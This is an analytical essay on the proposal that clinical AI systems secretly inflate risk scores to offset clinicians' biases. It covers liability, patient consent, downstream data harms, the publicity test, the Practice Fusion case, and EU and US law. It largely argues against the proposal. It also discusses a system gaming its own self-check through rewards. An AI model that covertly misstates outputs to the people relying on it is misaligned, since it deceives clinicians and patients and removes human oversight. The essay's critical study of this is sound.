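An honest score of 24% would have supported the clinician's decision not to treat, but the false score of 40% appears to contradict it. In the brain-bleed case, 50% of participants sided against the radiologist when the AI's finding matched the radiologist's, and 72.9% did when it didn't. The participants read short written cases in which the AI gave a genuine yes-or-no finding, so the figures do not predict how a real jury would respond to an inflated percentage. But they do suggest that a developer who inflates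 the score could create a legal problem that the clinician would not otherwise have had.

Evidence about the AI's mistakes helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case. In the lung-cancer case, the drop from 78.7% to 73.1% could easily be chance, with roughly 136 participants per version. A clinician who was shown an inflated score could not properly use such evidence in their defence anyway. A score of 40% implies that 60% of such patients do not have the illness, but 76% do not have it if their true risk is 24%. Error rates measured on the system's real estimates would make the inflated warning look more reliable than it was.

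Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up that Bernstein and colleagues ran with nearly 300 mock jurors, and Bettelheim reports that double-checking an AI's results could also reduce a doctor's risk of losing a lawsuit. This clinician might benefit from re-examining the patient, but checking the screen again would only show the same 40%.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) covers doctors who accept an AI's advice as well as those who reject it. Participants read about a fictional patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after her physician consulted the hospital's AI about a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision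 was from 1 to 7.

On average, 1,202 laypeople in the United States rated accepting standard advice 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74. They rated accepting nonstandard advice 5.16 and rejecting it 5.03, a much smaller difference. These results replicated those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). The 248 German physicians also rated rejecting standard advice lower than accepting it, at 5.31 against 6.03. Their views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

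These ratings suggest that a clinician who accepts the false score and treats the patient unnecessarily could appear more reasonable than one who rejects it and makes the right decision, because treatment looks like standard care at 40%. The differences in ratings are modest, and they come from a single invented case in which nobody had falsified the advice.

In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists said they worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. An inflated score might therefore influence the clinician partly by making disagreement legally riskier, even if it does not change his estimate of the patient's risk. That weakens the claim that he still makes the decision himself.

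If the true risk is 34%, a biased clinician who overrides an inflated score should have treated the patient, and an honest score would have counted against him too. But if he gives the score only a quarter of the weight, the advisor shows 82% to compensate, and the record then makes his misjudgement about a borderline patient look reckless.

It is unclear whether the developer would share the legal responsibility. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports that courts in England and Wales have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. It also quotes the doctors' organisation Medical Protection,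 which fears that clinicians who follow bad advice from an AI will become the "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim.

Neither example involves a developer who falsified an output on purpose. Such a developer should find it harder to argue that the final decision was the clinician's, because the clinician based it on falsified information. But the clinician would first have to discover the falsification.

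The American Medical Association wants laws that protect physicians who decline to follow an AI's recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Such a law could protect a clinician who overrode a false score, even if he never learned it was false.

A hospital that secretly altered an AI's scores to counteract its clinicians' biases would at least owe those clinicians a way to defend themselves. It would have to store the real estimate with every altered score, hand it over as soon as anyone questioned a decision, and pay for any legal trouble the alteration caused. The first lawsuit would then probably reveal the practice to every clinician in the hospital. If the hospital kept quiet to protect the practice, the clinician would have to defend himself against evidence the hospital knew to be false.

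## What is owed to the patient?

Swaminathan and Danks support their second condition, that the patient would consent to the deception, with a single sentence and a reference to Daniel Sokol's *Can deceiving patients be morally acceptable?* (*BMJ*, 2007). Sokol discusses doctors who deceive their own patients, so the person whose consent matters is also the person being lied to. In Swaminathan and Danks's case, the developer lies to the clinician but relies on the patient's consent. The patient may also be deceived, because the clinician can repeat the false score to her.

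### What hypothetical consent can justify

A surgeon who operates on an unconscious accident victim relies on hypothetical consent. He can't ask her, delay could kill her, and almost everyone in her position would want the operation. His best guide to what she wants is what she would have said. If she were awake, he would have to ask her, and if she refused, he could not justify operating on the grounds that most people would have agreed.

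Ronald Dworkin's essay *The Original Position* (1973) explains why a hypothetical agreement does not bind anyone. Suppose the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value, and on Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. No one may force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday. What someone would have agreed to can still be evidence of what is good for them. But if hypothetical consent matters only as evidence of benefit, saying that the patient would consent to the deception adds little to the claim that it benefits her, which the developer has to prove anyway.

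Most patients are awake and competent, so a hospital could ask them. In their 2024 paper, Swaminathan and Danks call hypothetical consent a very difficult question and say that asking explicitly could undo the benefits of compensation, presumably because the clinician might find out. They suggest adapting methods from social casework, which often requires consent from people whose own values conflict. But a caseworker can talk to the client, while the developer can't ask the patient because the plan depends on secrecy. The surgeon can't ask either, because his patient is unconscious, but he can tell her everything when she wakes up. The developer has to keep the plan secret even after treatment.

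Even real consent would not release the developer from what he owes to the clinician or to other patients.

### Which question would she be answering?

Almost anyone would say yes to "Would you accept a lie that gets you proper care?", because the lie in that question is certain to work. A developer has to decide before he knows whether a lie will help the patient, so he should ask, "Would you accept a system that may misstate your condition to your doctor?" To be fair, the question should also mention that the hospital may be wrong about the doctor, that the patient may receive a treatment she does not need, and that the false figure may reach her and stay in her record.

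A patient can sensibly say yes to the first question and no to the second. In one of the earlier examples, raising every score did slightly more harm than good. A patient who knew this about her hospital, but did not know her own risk, would have no selfish reason to agree.

The patient would also want to know the alternatives. Asking her about the deception would reveal that the hospital believes her doctor underrates patients like her, and many people would then ask for a different doctor. Deceiving the doctor to counteract his bias keeps her in his care without telling her what the hospital suspects.

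### This patient or a reasonable one?

The 2023 condition requires the developer to predict the wishes of a patient he has never met. The 2024 version is easier to apply because it replaces the patient's views with those of a reasonable person.

But it is unclear what a reasonable patient would accept. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service misled hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, about their syphilis and withheld treatment so it could study the disease. A Black patient who knows this may want no secret arrangements in her care, however kind the motive, and it would be hard to call that unreasonable.

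According to *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), informed consent law requires disclosure of whatever is material to a reasonable patient's decision to accept a health care service. A reasonable patient would surely want to know that someone had changed her risk estimate from 34% to 50%. So although the reasonable-patient standard is meant to make it unnecessary to ask the patient, it is also a reason to tell her about the change.

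Swaminathan's system would infer consent from a patient's stated preferences and the risks she has accepted before, but this evidence is weak. A patient who has said "do everything you can" has expressed a preference about treatment, not about whether the system may lie to her doctor. A patient who accepted a dangerous operation did so to have a tumour removed, and she should have been given accurate figures when she decided.

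Swaminathan adds that consent varies with demographics. A system that used this variation would infer a Black patient's wishes partly from her race, to correct a doctor who infers how ill she is from her race. Swaminathan also represents consent as a range, which leaves open how much consent is enough. If the system estimates that 60% to 80% of similar patients would agree, and the developer goes ahead whenever the figure is above 50%, he acts against the wishes of 200 to 400 of every 1,000 such patients.

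### What people say about deceptive machines

Surveys could show what patients would accept, but existing ones mostly ask about other kinds of lies. Swaminathan cites a 2024 study by Mao, Hu and Kim on AI doctors who lie to patients about their diagnosis. By her account, patients accepted some well-meant lies that did not significantly harm their autonomy or trust, and responded more favourably to a complete lie from an AI doctor than from a human one. She does not say how many people took part. These were the kind of lies that spare patients distress, whereas an inflated risk would probably frighten a patient who heard it.

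*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, a survey of 498 people by Andres Rosero and colleagues, also included a lie to a patient. Brewer Gillham (2024), in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, describes its three stories, in which a robot carer tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband will be home soon, a cleaning robot secretly films a visitor, and a robot in a shop falsely complains of pain. Participants approved of the lie to the woman more than the other two deceptions because it spared her pain. But she may be unable to retain the truth, and the lie does not decide her treatment, so we can learn little from their approval about misleading a doctor who is choosing a drug.

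Chakraborti and Kambhampati's earthquake survey comes closer, because the lies help a team that is searching for victims. In it, 49 participants judged their own lies to a human teammate, 50 judged a robot's lies to a human, and 48 judged their own lies to a robot. They rated on a five-point scale whether giving untrue information was fine when it improved the team's performance or explained a plan more effectively. Most were positive or neutral about most of the behaviour until they learned that the teammate would probably find out, and then they remained positive only when the deceived teammate was a robot. This is weak support for deceiving clinicians, because a lawsuit could expose the deception.

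In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) put some participants in a position like the patient's, where a machine deceived someone else for the participant's benefit. The researchers recruited 810 people in the United States, of whom 424 passed the attention checks and finished. Each read five stories, about a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, and spokespeople for a drug company and a government. In each story, a human or an AI deceived someone to benefit the participant, deceived the participant to benefit someone else, or deceived one stranger to benefit another. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how morally permissible the behaviour was, how much they would trust the deceiver, and how willing they would be to acquire its services.

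People who benefited from the deception rated it only 0.09 points more permissible than people with no stake in it (95% confidence interval about −0.4 to 0.5). Ratings differed by 0.02 points between human and AI deceivers. The first result counts a little against the assumption that a patient will approve of a lie because she gains from it. But none of the stories involved medical care, and people may value their health more than a good advertisement. Also, the machine in the marketing story states no falsehood, but exploits many people's mistaken belief that a quarter is more than a third.

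How a patient feels about being lied to is a poor guide to what she would think of lies to her clinician. She might forgive a comforting lie about her own illness but object to a machine misleading the person she relies on to check it. Or she might hate being lied to but not mind a lie to a doctor who would otherwise neglect her. A hospital could find out what patients think, without alerting any particular clinician, by surveying patients at other hospitals. It could give half of them a short description of the practice and the rest a full one that includes its error rates and the alternatives. A large difference between the two groups' answers would show that the expected consent depends heavily on the wording.

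### Agreeing to treatment on a false figure

Suppose a patient has a 34% chance of having a serious illness. A drug prevents a dangerous complication in 20 of every 100 people who have the illness, and causes serious bleeding in 6 of every 100 people who take it. If a complication and a bleed are equally bad, the drug is worth taking when the risk of illness is above 6/20, or 30%, and this is the guideline's threshold. But the patient once nursed her mother through a serious bleed, and she considers a bleed one and a half times as bad as the complication. For her, the drug is worth taking only above

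1.5 × 6 / 20 = 45%

| Risk she hears | Complications prevented per 100 such patients | Serious bleeds per 100 | By the guideline's values | By her values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34%, the true figure | 6.8 | 6 | Take it (6.8 against 6) | Decline (6.8 against 9) |
| 50%, the false figure | 10 | 6 | Take it (10 against 6) | Take it (10 against 9) |

The clinician sees 50%, recommends the drug and tells the patient what the screen shows. She accepts. Her care has improved by the system's standard, because the guideline recommends treatment at her true figure of 34% and the clinician would otherwise have sent her home. But she has taken a drug that is not worth its risk by her own standard, and she would have declined it if she had known the true figure. The same happens to any patient whose own threshold for taking the drug is between 34% and 50%.

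The patient might avoid this if the clinician tells her his final estimate, because the correction brings that estimate to 34%. But then whether her consent is informed depends on which number he happens to mention, and she may see the 50% herself on the hospital's patient website.

If asked beforehand, the patient might well have agreed to a lie that got her proper care, but to her, proper care meant no drug. Swaminathan holds that the system should follow the patient's preference even when it is mistaken, so by that rule the deception went wrong here.

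Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask what a patient is consenting to if the doctor withholds part of the truth. They mention *Chester v Afshar* (2004), in which the UK's highest court at the time held a surgeon liable for failing to warn a patient of a 1–2% risk of paralysis. She did not have to prove that she would never have had the operation. On that reasoning, a doctor can wrong a patient by leaving out a risk even if she might have agreed anyway, and a developer cannot excuse a false figure by showing that the patient would probably have accepted the treatment.

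A supporter of compensation can reply that the clinician's bias already prevents informed consent. If he sees the honest score of 34%, he arrives at 26% and never offers the drug, so the patient has no choice to make. This is a serious wrong, and a patient who shares the guideline's values is worse off without the lie. But the hospital could give her the choice honestly by showing her the score and the guideline's recommendation, so that she can ask why her doctor disagrees.

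*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* gives a further reason to do this. It draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill to argue that patients should be "fellow workers" in interpreting a decision-support system's output, not just people whose preferences the doctor takes into account. A patient may know, for instance, that her symptoms began when she started a new medicine, which might take six points off the estimate. She can see that this could change the decision if she hears 34%, but she may not bother to mention it if she hears 50%. Relying on the patient is risky, because someone who is ill, frightened or used to doctors dismissing her may not argue, and a biased clinician may dismiss her again.

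In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Joshua Hatherley argues that doctors who use machine learning for decision support have no duty to tell their patients. He thinks it is inconsistent to require doctors to disclose the risk of a biased algorithm but not the risk from their own implicit biases. He also thinks hospitals could use disclosure to avoid responsibility for systems they should have fixed or not used.

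Even if a patient need not know about the system, she may still need to know that it compensates for the clinician's biases. A doctor can give her a true figure without mentioning where it came from, but compensation makes the figure false. Hatherley also confines his argument to "locked" systems, which have stopped learning, so it does not cover a system that keeps adapting to a clinician. His warning about responsibility does apply, because a line on the admission form saying that scores may differ from the system's estimates would protect the hospital more than the patient.

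### The figure in her record

Chingarande (2026), in *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, calls the spread of false information through a doctor "testimonial contamination". A clinician unknowingly reasons from false information and passes it to a patient as medical knowledge, and the patient acts on it because she trusts the clinician. In a hypothetical example, hackers insert fake images into a hospital's system, a radiologist reports a lung nodule that does not exist, and the patient has a needless biopsy with a 5% risk of a collapsed lung. A developer who wants to help patients has a better motive than the hackers, but a false score would reach the patient in the same way.

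The score also reaches people the developer didn't design it for. The developer chose 50% for a clinician who would average it with his own estimate of 18%. A specialist who correctly estimates 34% and also averages it with the score arrives at 42%. A life insurer might charge the patient more. A health insurer might pay for a drug because of the false figure, and then the developer has deceived the insurer too. The patient could ask the hospital to correct an error in her record, but she has no reason to suspect this one.

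Later models could learn from the false scores too. Suppose a model trains on records in which Black patients' scores are 16 points too high and everyone else's are accurate. If it can identify race, directly or from other data, it learns that a score of 50% means a 34% risk for Black patients and a 50% risk for others, so it subtracts 16 points from Black patients' scores. If a second hospital with accurate scores then adopts the model, it will lower a Black patient's score of 34% to 18%, the same underestimate that the false scores were meant to correct in the biased clinician.

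Research on treatments could go wrong as well. Suppose that 25 of every 100 people with the illness develop the complication without the drug, and 5 do with it. Researchers who believe the 50% score expect 12.5 complications per 100 untreated patients. But the patients' real chance of having the illness is 34%, so 8.5 per 100 would develop the complication without the drug, and 1.7 do with it. The researchers conclude that the drug prevented 10.8 complications per 100 patients, when it prevented 6.8. A guideline based on their work would recommend the drug to people whom it harms more than it helps.

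A hospital could prevent most of this by showing the false score only on the clinician's screen and putting the real estimate in the permanent record. But the clinician might open the record and see 34%. The hospital would also have to keep the false score somewhere else, in case he had to defend his decision.

### Other patients

Suppose a hospital has one monitored bed and two Black patients who need it. One has a 34% risk and sees a biased clinician, so the AI raises her score to 50%. The other has a 42% risk and sees an unbiased clinician, so the AI reports her score accurately. A bed manager who goes by the scores gives the bed to the lower-risk patient, and the patient who goes without it also belongs to the group the hospital meant to protect.

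Moving resources in this way is not always unfair. If a clinician has, out of bias, been giving beds to white patients who needed them less than others did, those patients had no claim to the beds, and a correction that sends the beds elsewhere does not wrong them. This argument works when the biased clinician allocates the bed himself, because the false score brings his estimate to the true risk, but it fails when an unbiased person takes the same score at face value.

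Other patients also need people to believe their records. In Chingarande's example, the radiologist doubts every image she reads after learning about the fakes, including the real ones. Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe a similar problem with placebos, which work only while patients trust their doctors and stop working as the deception becomes widely known. If the public learned that a hospital had raised Black patients' scores, doctors elsewhere might discount a Black patient's accurate score of 34%, even though her own doctor may have treated her fairly. The second condition doesn't require anyone to consider whether she would agree to the deception, because it covers only the patient the deception is meant to help.

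## Who may decide, and could the practice be public?

Somebody has to weigh the clinician's claim to accurate information against the patient's need for treatment and the interests of everyone else who relies on her record. Swaminathan and Danks give this job to the developer. In her thesis, Swaminathan defines the developer as the person or team that creates, maintains and refines the algorithm.

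She defends the developer's authority by pointing out that we accept reasonable limits on liberty to protect other people's rights. But legislatures set those limits openly, so the comparison does not support letting a private company set them in secret.

### An imagined audience and a real one

Swaminathan and Danks propose a self-check in which the system tests its output against an imagined professional body or court. This might catch crude mistakes, such as a score of 82% for a patient whose chart shows no sign of disease.

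When an AI system imagines whether a panel would approve its deception, the system itself generates the facts, the arguments and the verdict. Suppose it misclassifies a clinician as biased when he is following a defensible rule of treating only patients whose risk is above 40%. The imagined panel has only the system's information, so it approves the false score. A real panel could ask the clinician, and he would explain his rule.

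In an earlier example, a screen flagged 125 clinicians as biased, but 45 of them were unbiased. The system has similar evidence against all 125, so an imagined panel that accepts the evidence in one case will probably accept it in the rest, and 36% of the approvals will be wrong. Suppose instead that a real panel reads the charts, hears the clinicians, and clears 30 of the 45 unbiased clinicians and 8 of the 80 biased ones. Of the 87 clinicians left, 15 (17%) are unbiased.

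A system that learns from rewards may also learn to pass its own check. If it is rewarded for each correct treatment but can show a score only after predicting approval, it gains reward by predicting approval more often. A real court's standard would not shift with the system's rewards in this way.

Swaminathan's advice to keep the deception untraceable makes the check even less convincing. A court would ask for the logs, and a developer who had followed her advice might have none that showed what happened. The audience could also be real rather than imaginary, even if the deception is kept secret from the clinician. A hospital could show the evidence to a confidential panel without telling him, although he would then have no chance to answer it.

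### Developer, hospital, committee or regulator

| | What it knows | What it stands to gain or lose | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its error rates and the size of the correction, but little about the patient or the clinician's reasons | Sales, and a reputation for good results | Customers, regulators and courts, if they learn of the adjustment |
| Hospital | Charts, complaints and patients' results, and it can question the clinician | A quiet correction avoids a dispute, but exposure could bring lawsuits | Patients, staff, regulators and courts |
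| Ethics committee | The arguments on several sides, but often little about the statistics | Less money at stake, though its members may work for the hospital | Usually the hospital that appointed it |
| Regulator | Results from many hospitals, and documents it can demand, but few details of individual cases | Its reputation, and pressure from industry and politicians | Legislature and courts |

The developer can best judge whether the software works as designed, but it is poorly placed to tell whether the clinician is biased. The hospital is better placed to tell, though it has a reason to prefer deception, because secretly correcting for the clinician's bias costs less than investigating it. An ethics committee has less to gain from the decision, but in many hospitals it can only advise.

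Medical research already has a procedure for approving deception, and researchers can't approve their own plans alone. Under the US rules for federally supported research on people, a review board may allow researchers to withhold information from participants if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the research could not practicably go ahead otherwise. Researchers must also explain the deception afterwards whenever appropriate. A trial that used false scores on written cases might qualify, but one involving seriously ill patients would probably exceed minimal risk.

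A hospital could combine these sources of knowledge by having the developer document the correction, clinicians from elsewhere review the evidence of bias, and an outside body able to stop the practice oversee it. This would catch more mistakes than self-review. Many more people would also know about the deception, so its supporters need to ask what would happen if everyone knew.

### The publicity test

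The publicity test requires that a practice could be stated and defended openly to those it affects. In *Lying*, Sissela Bok explains why consulting one's conscience is not enough: a liar who imagines an audience can choose one that agrees with him. Consulting colleagues may not be enough either, because they may share his interests and blind spots. She wants a justification that could persuade reasonable people of all allegiances, including those who would be deceived. A developer should therefore be able to defend the practice to clinicians as well as to other developers.

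John Rawls's publicity condition in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) requires people choosing principles of justice for their society to assume that everyone will know those principles. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he adds that citizens should have access to the general beliefs that support the principles and to their full justification. Rawls was writing about a society's main institutions, so his condition applies to hospital software only by analogy. Applied this way, it would require clinicians to know that scores may be false, how the hospital decides who is biased, and why it deceives those clinicians instead of telling them about their bias.

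Both versions draw on Kant, who held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that this is only a negative test, so a maxim that passes may still be unjust. It also finds in Kant's text two ways a maxim can fail the test. A reasonable public would reject the maxim, or announcing the plan would defeat it, which is the idea Kant uses in his examples.

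The second idea gives strange results by itself. A ruler powerful enough to overcome all resistance can announce almost any plan and still carry it out. Likewise, a hospital that forced clinicians to follow every score could falsify the scores openly. An assessor therefore has to ask both whether compensation would still work if clinicians knew about it and whether they could reasonably accept it.

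### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, argues in *Methods of Ethics* that secrecy can make an otherwise wrong act right. Some acts, he says, do good only while they remain rare. If advertising such an act would lead too many people to copy it, a person may be right to do it secretly but wrong to recommend it. He concludes that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. Bernard Williams called the view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because a few enlightened people would manage everyone else by principles they kept to themselves.

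Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They argue that consequentialism seems to imply that it is sometimes right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly. Brad Hooker replies in *Publicity in morality*, defending the requirement that moral rules be suitable for teaching and for justifying our behaviour to others. If rightness depends only on the results of each act, which Hooker denies, de Lazari-Radek and Singer have the stronger argument, since publicity can change an act's results.

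A developer's best available reply to the publicity test comes from Sidgwick. If false scores help patients only while clinicians don't know about them, this may be a reason to keep the practice secret. But Sidgwick thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that such an exception would do no harm overall. He also warned that concealment damages the person's habit of telling the truth.

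Sidgwick considers someone who lies about how he voted in a secret ballot. The lie may make people distrust what others say about their votes, but that distrust helps keep the ballot secret. Distrust of risk scores defeats their purpose, because it makes clinicians ignore information they need. Sidgwick also suspects that professions that relax an ordinary moral rule for their own members usually do so for the convenience of individuals, not for the good of the community. A developer who finds it easier to adjust a score than to confront a customer's doctor should take this suspicion seriously.

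### One lie and a policy of lying

Disclosing a single false score defeats it, because a clinician who sees "50%, but really 34%" will use 34%. This does little to show that the deception is unjust, since a police raid on the mafia would also fail if the police announced the date, and that doesn't make the raid unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show that a maxim can be too specific for the publicity test. The police can publish the general rule that they may make unannounced raids under certain conditions, and keep the date secret.

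The corresponding rule for a hospital might be "We may misstate risk scores to clinicians whose records show bias, without telling them which scores." To see how much of the benefit remains under this rule, suppose 1,000 clinicians treat equal numbers of patients from a group whose risk 100 of the clinicians underestimate. The hospital flags 80 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, and adds 16 points to the scores it shows them. As before, every clinician weighs the score and their own estimate equally, and the biased clinicians' own estimates are 16 points too low.

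After the announcement, clinicians subtract something from every score because any score might be false. Let d be the number of points by which this lowers their final estimates. The flagged biased clinicians and the 855 unflagged unbiased ones are then d points too low, the 20 biased clinicians whom the screen missed are 8 + d too low, and the 45 wrongly flagged clinicians are 8 − d too high. If patients are spread evenly and harm rises steadily with distance from the treatment threshold, the total harm is proportional to

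80d² + 855d² + 20(8 + d)² + 45(8 − d)² = 1,000d² − 400d + 4,160

With honest scores, the total is 100 × 8² = 6,400, which the table sets at 100.

| Policy | Share of scores that clinicians suspect | Harm, compared with honest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Honest scores | None | 100 |
| Secret adjustment | None | 65 |
| Announced adjustment | One in eight (the true share) | 74 |
| Announced adjustment | One in five | 95 |
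| Announced adjustment | One in two | 290 |

An announced policy therefore keeps about three-quarters of its benefit if clinicians know that only one in eight scores is false. It does more harm than honesty once they think more than about 21% are false. If they think half are false, about three-quarters of the harm comes from unbiased clinicians who disbelieve accurate scores. A hospital might struggle to convince its staff of the true rate just after admitting that it falsifies scores.

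The policy could also work as well in public as in secret. If every clinician is sure that he is fair, each will assume that the hospital adjusts only his colleagues' scores, and none will subtract the adjustment from his own. Compensation could then pass the part of Kant's test that rules out plans that publicity would defeat, but only because the biased clinicians wrongly believed they were fair.

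Clinicians would still have to be able to accept the policy. People accept unmarked police cars, which make drivers more careful because any car might belong to the police. Airport screeners accept being tested with fictitious weapons for a similar reason. Suspicion of risk scores has no such benefit, and a clinician could reasonably ask why the hospital doesn't tell him about his mistakes instead.

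### Practice Fusion

Practice Fusion, a US company, has already shown what can happen when someone secretly controls part of a decision-support system. It gave doctors free patient-record software and earned part of its money from drug companies that paid for alerts in the software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which the company accepted as true, Practice Fusion began discussing such a deal in 2013 with an opioid maker that the document calls Pharma Co. X. At first the two companies discussed screening patients for whether long-term opioids would suit them, including by checking for a history of substance abuse. They dropped that idea and designed an alert to increase sales of extended-release opioids, which are highly addictive.

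Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the alert would bring the opioid maker 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in revenue. One employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. The $959,700 contract stated that the project would follow evidence-based national guidelines. Staff at both companies read new federal guidelines that advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and, if they did prescribe opioids, to start with immediate-release ones. The staff did not build this advice into the alert.

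The system went live in July 2016. It prompted doctors to record a pain score, ask more about the pain, and then make a treatment plan. The plan's menu listed opioids, including extended-release ones, as equal alternatives to options such as physical therapy. The opioid maker's marketing staff had asked for extended-release opioids to be included, and Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved the request.

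By the end of November, the alert had appeared during 21 million visits to 97,000 healthcare providers. Practice Fusion's analysis found that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain, the worst result of the treatments it compared. In December, a lawyer for the opioid maker considered pausing the program. The material Practice Fusion then sent for legal review left out the commercial purpose, and the alert ran until spring 2019. It appeared about 230 million times, so the opioid maker paid less than half a cent per alert to reach doctors as they decided on treatment.

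Providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. That comparison doesn't measure the alerts' effect, because the alerts appeared for patients in pain, who were more likely to receive opioids anyway.

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* divides this into over $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture for the opioid scheme and about $118.6 million in civil settlements. The civil settlements also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts and claims that the company had fraudulently obtained certification for its software. The civil claims remained allegations, except for what Practice Fusion admitted in the criminal case.

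The Practice Fusion case differs from compensating for clinicians' biases in several ways. Practice Fusion wanted money, while Swaminathan and Danks's developer wants patients to get the right care. Practice Fusion misled doctors mainly about why its alert existed and whose interests it served. It did not falsify a risk score or tailor the alert to each doctor's biases. Its crime was taking payment to promote a product that federal health programmes would partly pay for, so a developer who falsified scores without any payment would not break that law.

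The case is still a warning about control. A doctor looking at the screen could not tell a commercial alert from a medical one, and the internal checks also failed. Anyone who judged the project by its contract would have thought it followed the guidelines. Letting a system review its own account of what it is doing creates the same problem. If a hospital let developers secretly adjust scores for good reasons, a later owner or sponsor could use the same mechanism for bad ones.

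Outside scrutiny was difficult too. The U.S. Department of Justice recorded that Practice Fusion did not disclose the conduct even after investigators formally demanded documents about the opioid maker. The 2020 agreement required the company to publish documents about the scheme and to have an independent organisation approve any sponsored alert in advance. Prosecutors later alleged that Practice Fusion had not given this organisation enough access to information and witnesses, and had not replaced it after it resigned. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* reports that the company denied any breach but agreed in March 2022 to a $200,000 fine and eleven more weeks under the agreement. An outside reviewer of compensation would need direct access to the real scores, the displayed scores and the code that connects them.

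### What European law allows

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has banned some AI systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques since February 2025. For the ban to apply, the technique must materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else.

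A false severity score meets most of this definition, but the definition also requires harm, so a breach is uncertain. If the clinician is biased and the system is right, the deception prevents harm. If the hospital has wrongly flagged him as biased, the false score may lead him to give a patient a dangerous drug she doesn't need. A regulator could find significant harm reasonably likely because the hospital knows that some of its flags are wrong. The hospital could reply that the policy reduces harm overall, but it is unclear under the Act whether benefits to some patients offset harm to others.

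Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards. It gives the patient's explicit consent as an example of those standards. This could protect a rehabilitation robot that gives misleading feedback to a patient who has agreed to it. It is unlikely to protect compensation, because the clinician is not being treated and has not consented. The recital also says that the ban can apply even if the provider does not intend to cause significant harm, so good motives are not a complete defence.

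The Act's rules for high-risk systems are a more definite obstacle. They cover AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, and most software for treatment decisions falls into this group. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output. A developer might meet this requirement by telling the hospital about the adjustment. But Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system can interpret its output correctly and decide whether to override it. If the clinician is one of those people, secretly adjusting the score would probably breach Article 14.

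These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would not apply directly, so an assessor should check the current text.

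Two older laws already apply. Article 7 of the Medical Device Regulation forbids misleading users about what a device does and how it performs. A developer probably breaches this article by selling software as a risk estimator when the software secretly shows something else. The General Data Protection Regulation generally requires an organisation to tell people how it uses their personal data. The record of a clinician's past decisions is his personal data, so a hospital that secretly profiled his biases would probably need an exemption, which it might not have.

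### What American law allows

The US approach depends partly on whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the software is intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but the condition is in the statute and still applies.

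A covertly adjusted score would almost certainly fail this condition, because it is based partly on a profile that the clinician can't see. The software would then lose the exemption. That alone would not make it illegal, but the developer might need the FDA's permission to sell it, and would have to tell the agency about the adjustment to get that permission honestly. US law also prohibits false or misleading labelling on a device. Instructions that describe the displayed score as the system's estimate would probably breach that rule, but whether the score itself counts as labelling is less clear.

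The Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". Section 92.210 of the rule requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These duties became mandatory in May 2025.

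It is uncertain whether compensating for racial bias breaches this rule, but the legal risk is serious. The adjustment is meant to stop discrimination, but it changes a patient's score because of her race. If her clinician is unbiased, she may receive an unnecessary drug that an equally ill white patient would not. The hospital could argue that it is correcting unequal treatment, but the rule has no general exception for well-meant adjustments, and the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions makes that argument harder to win.

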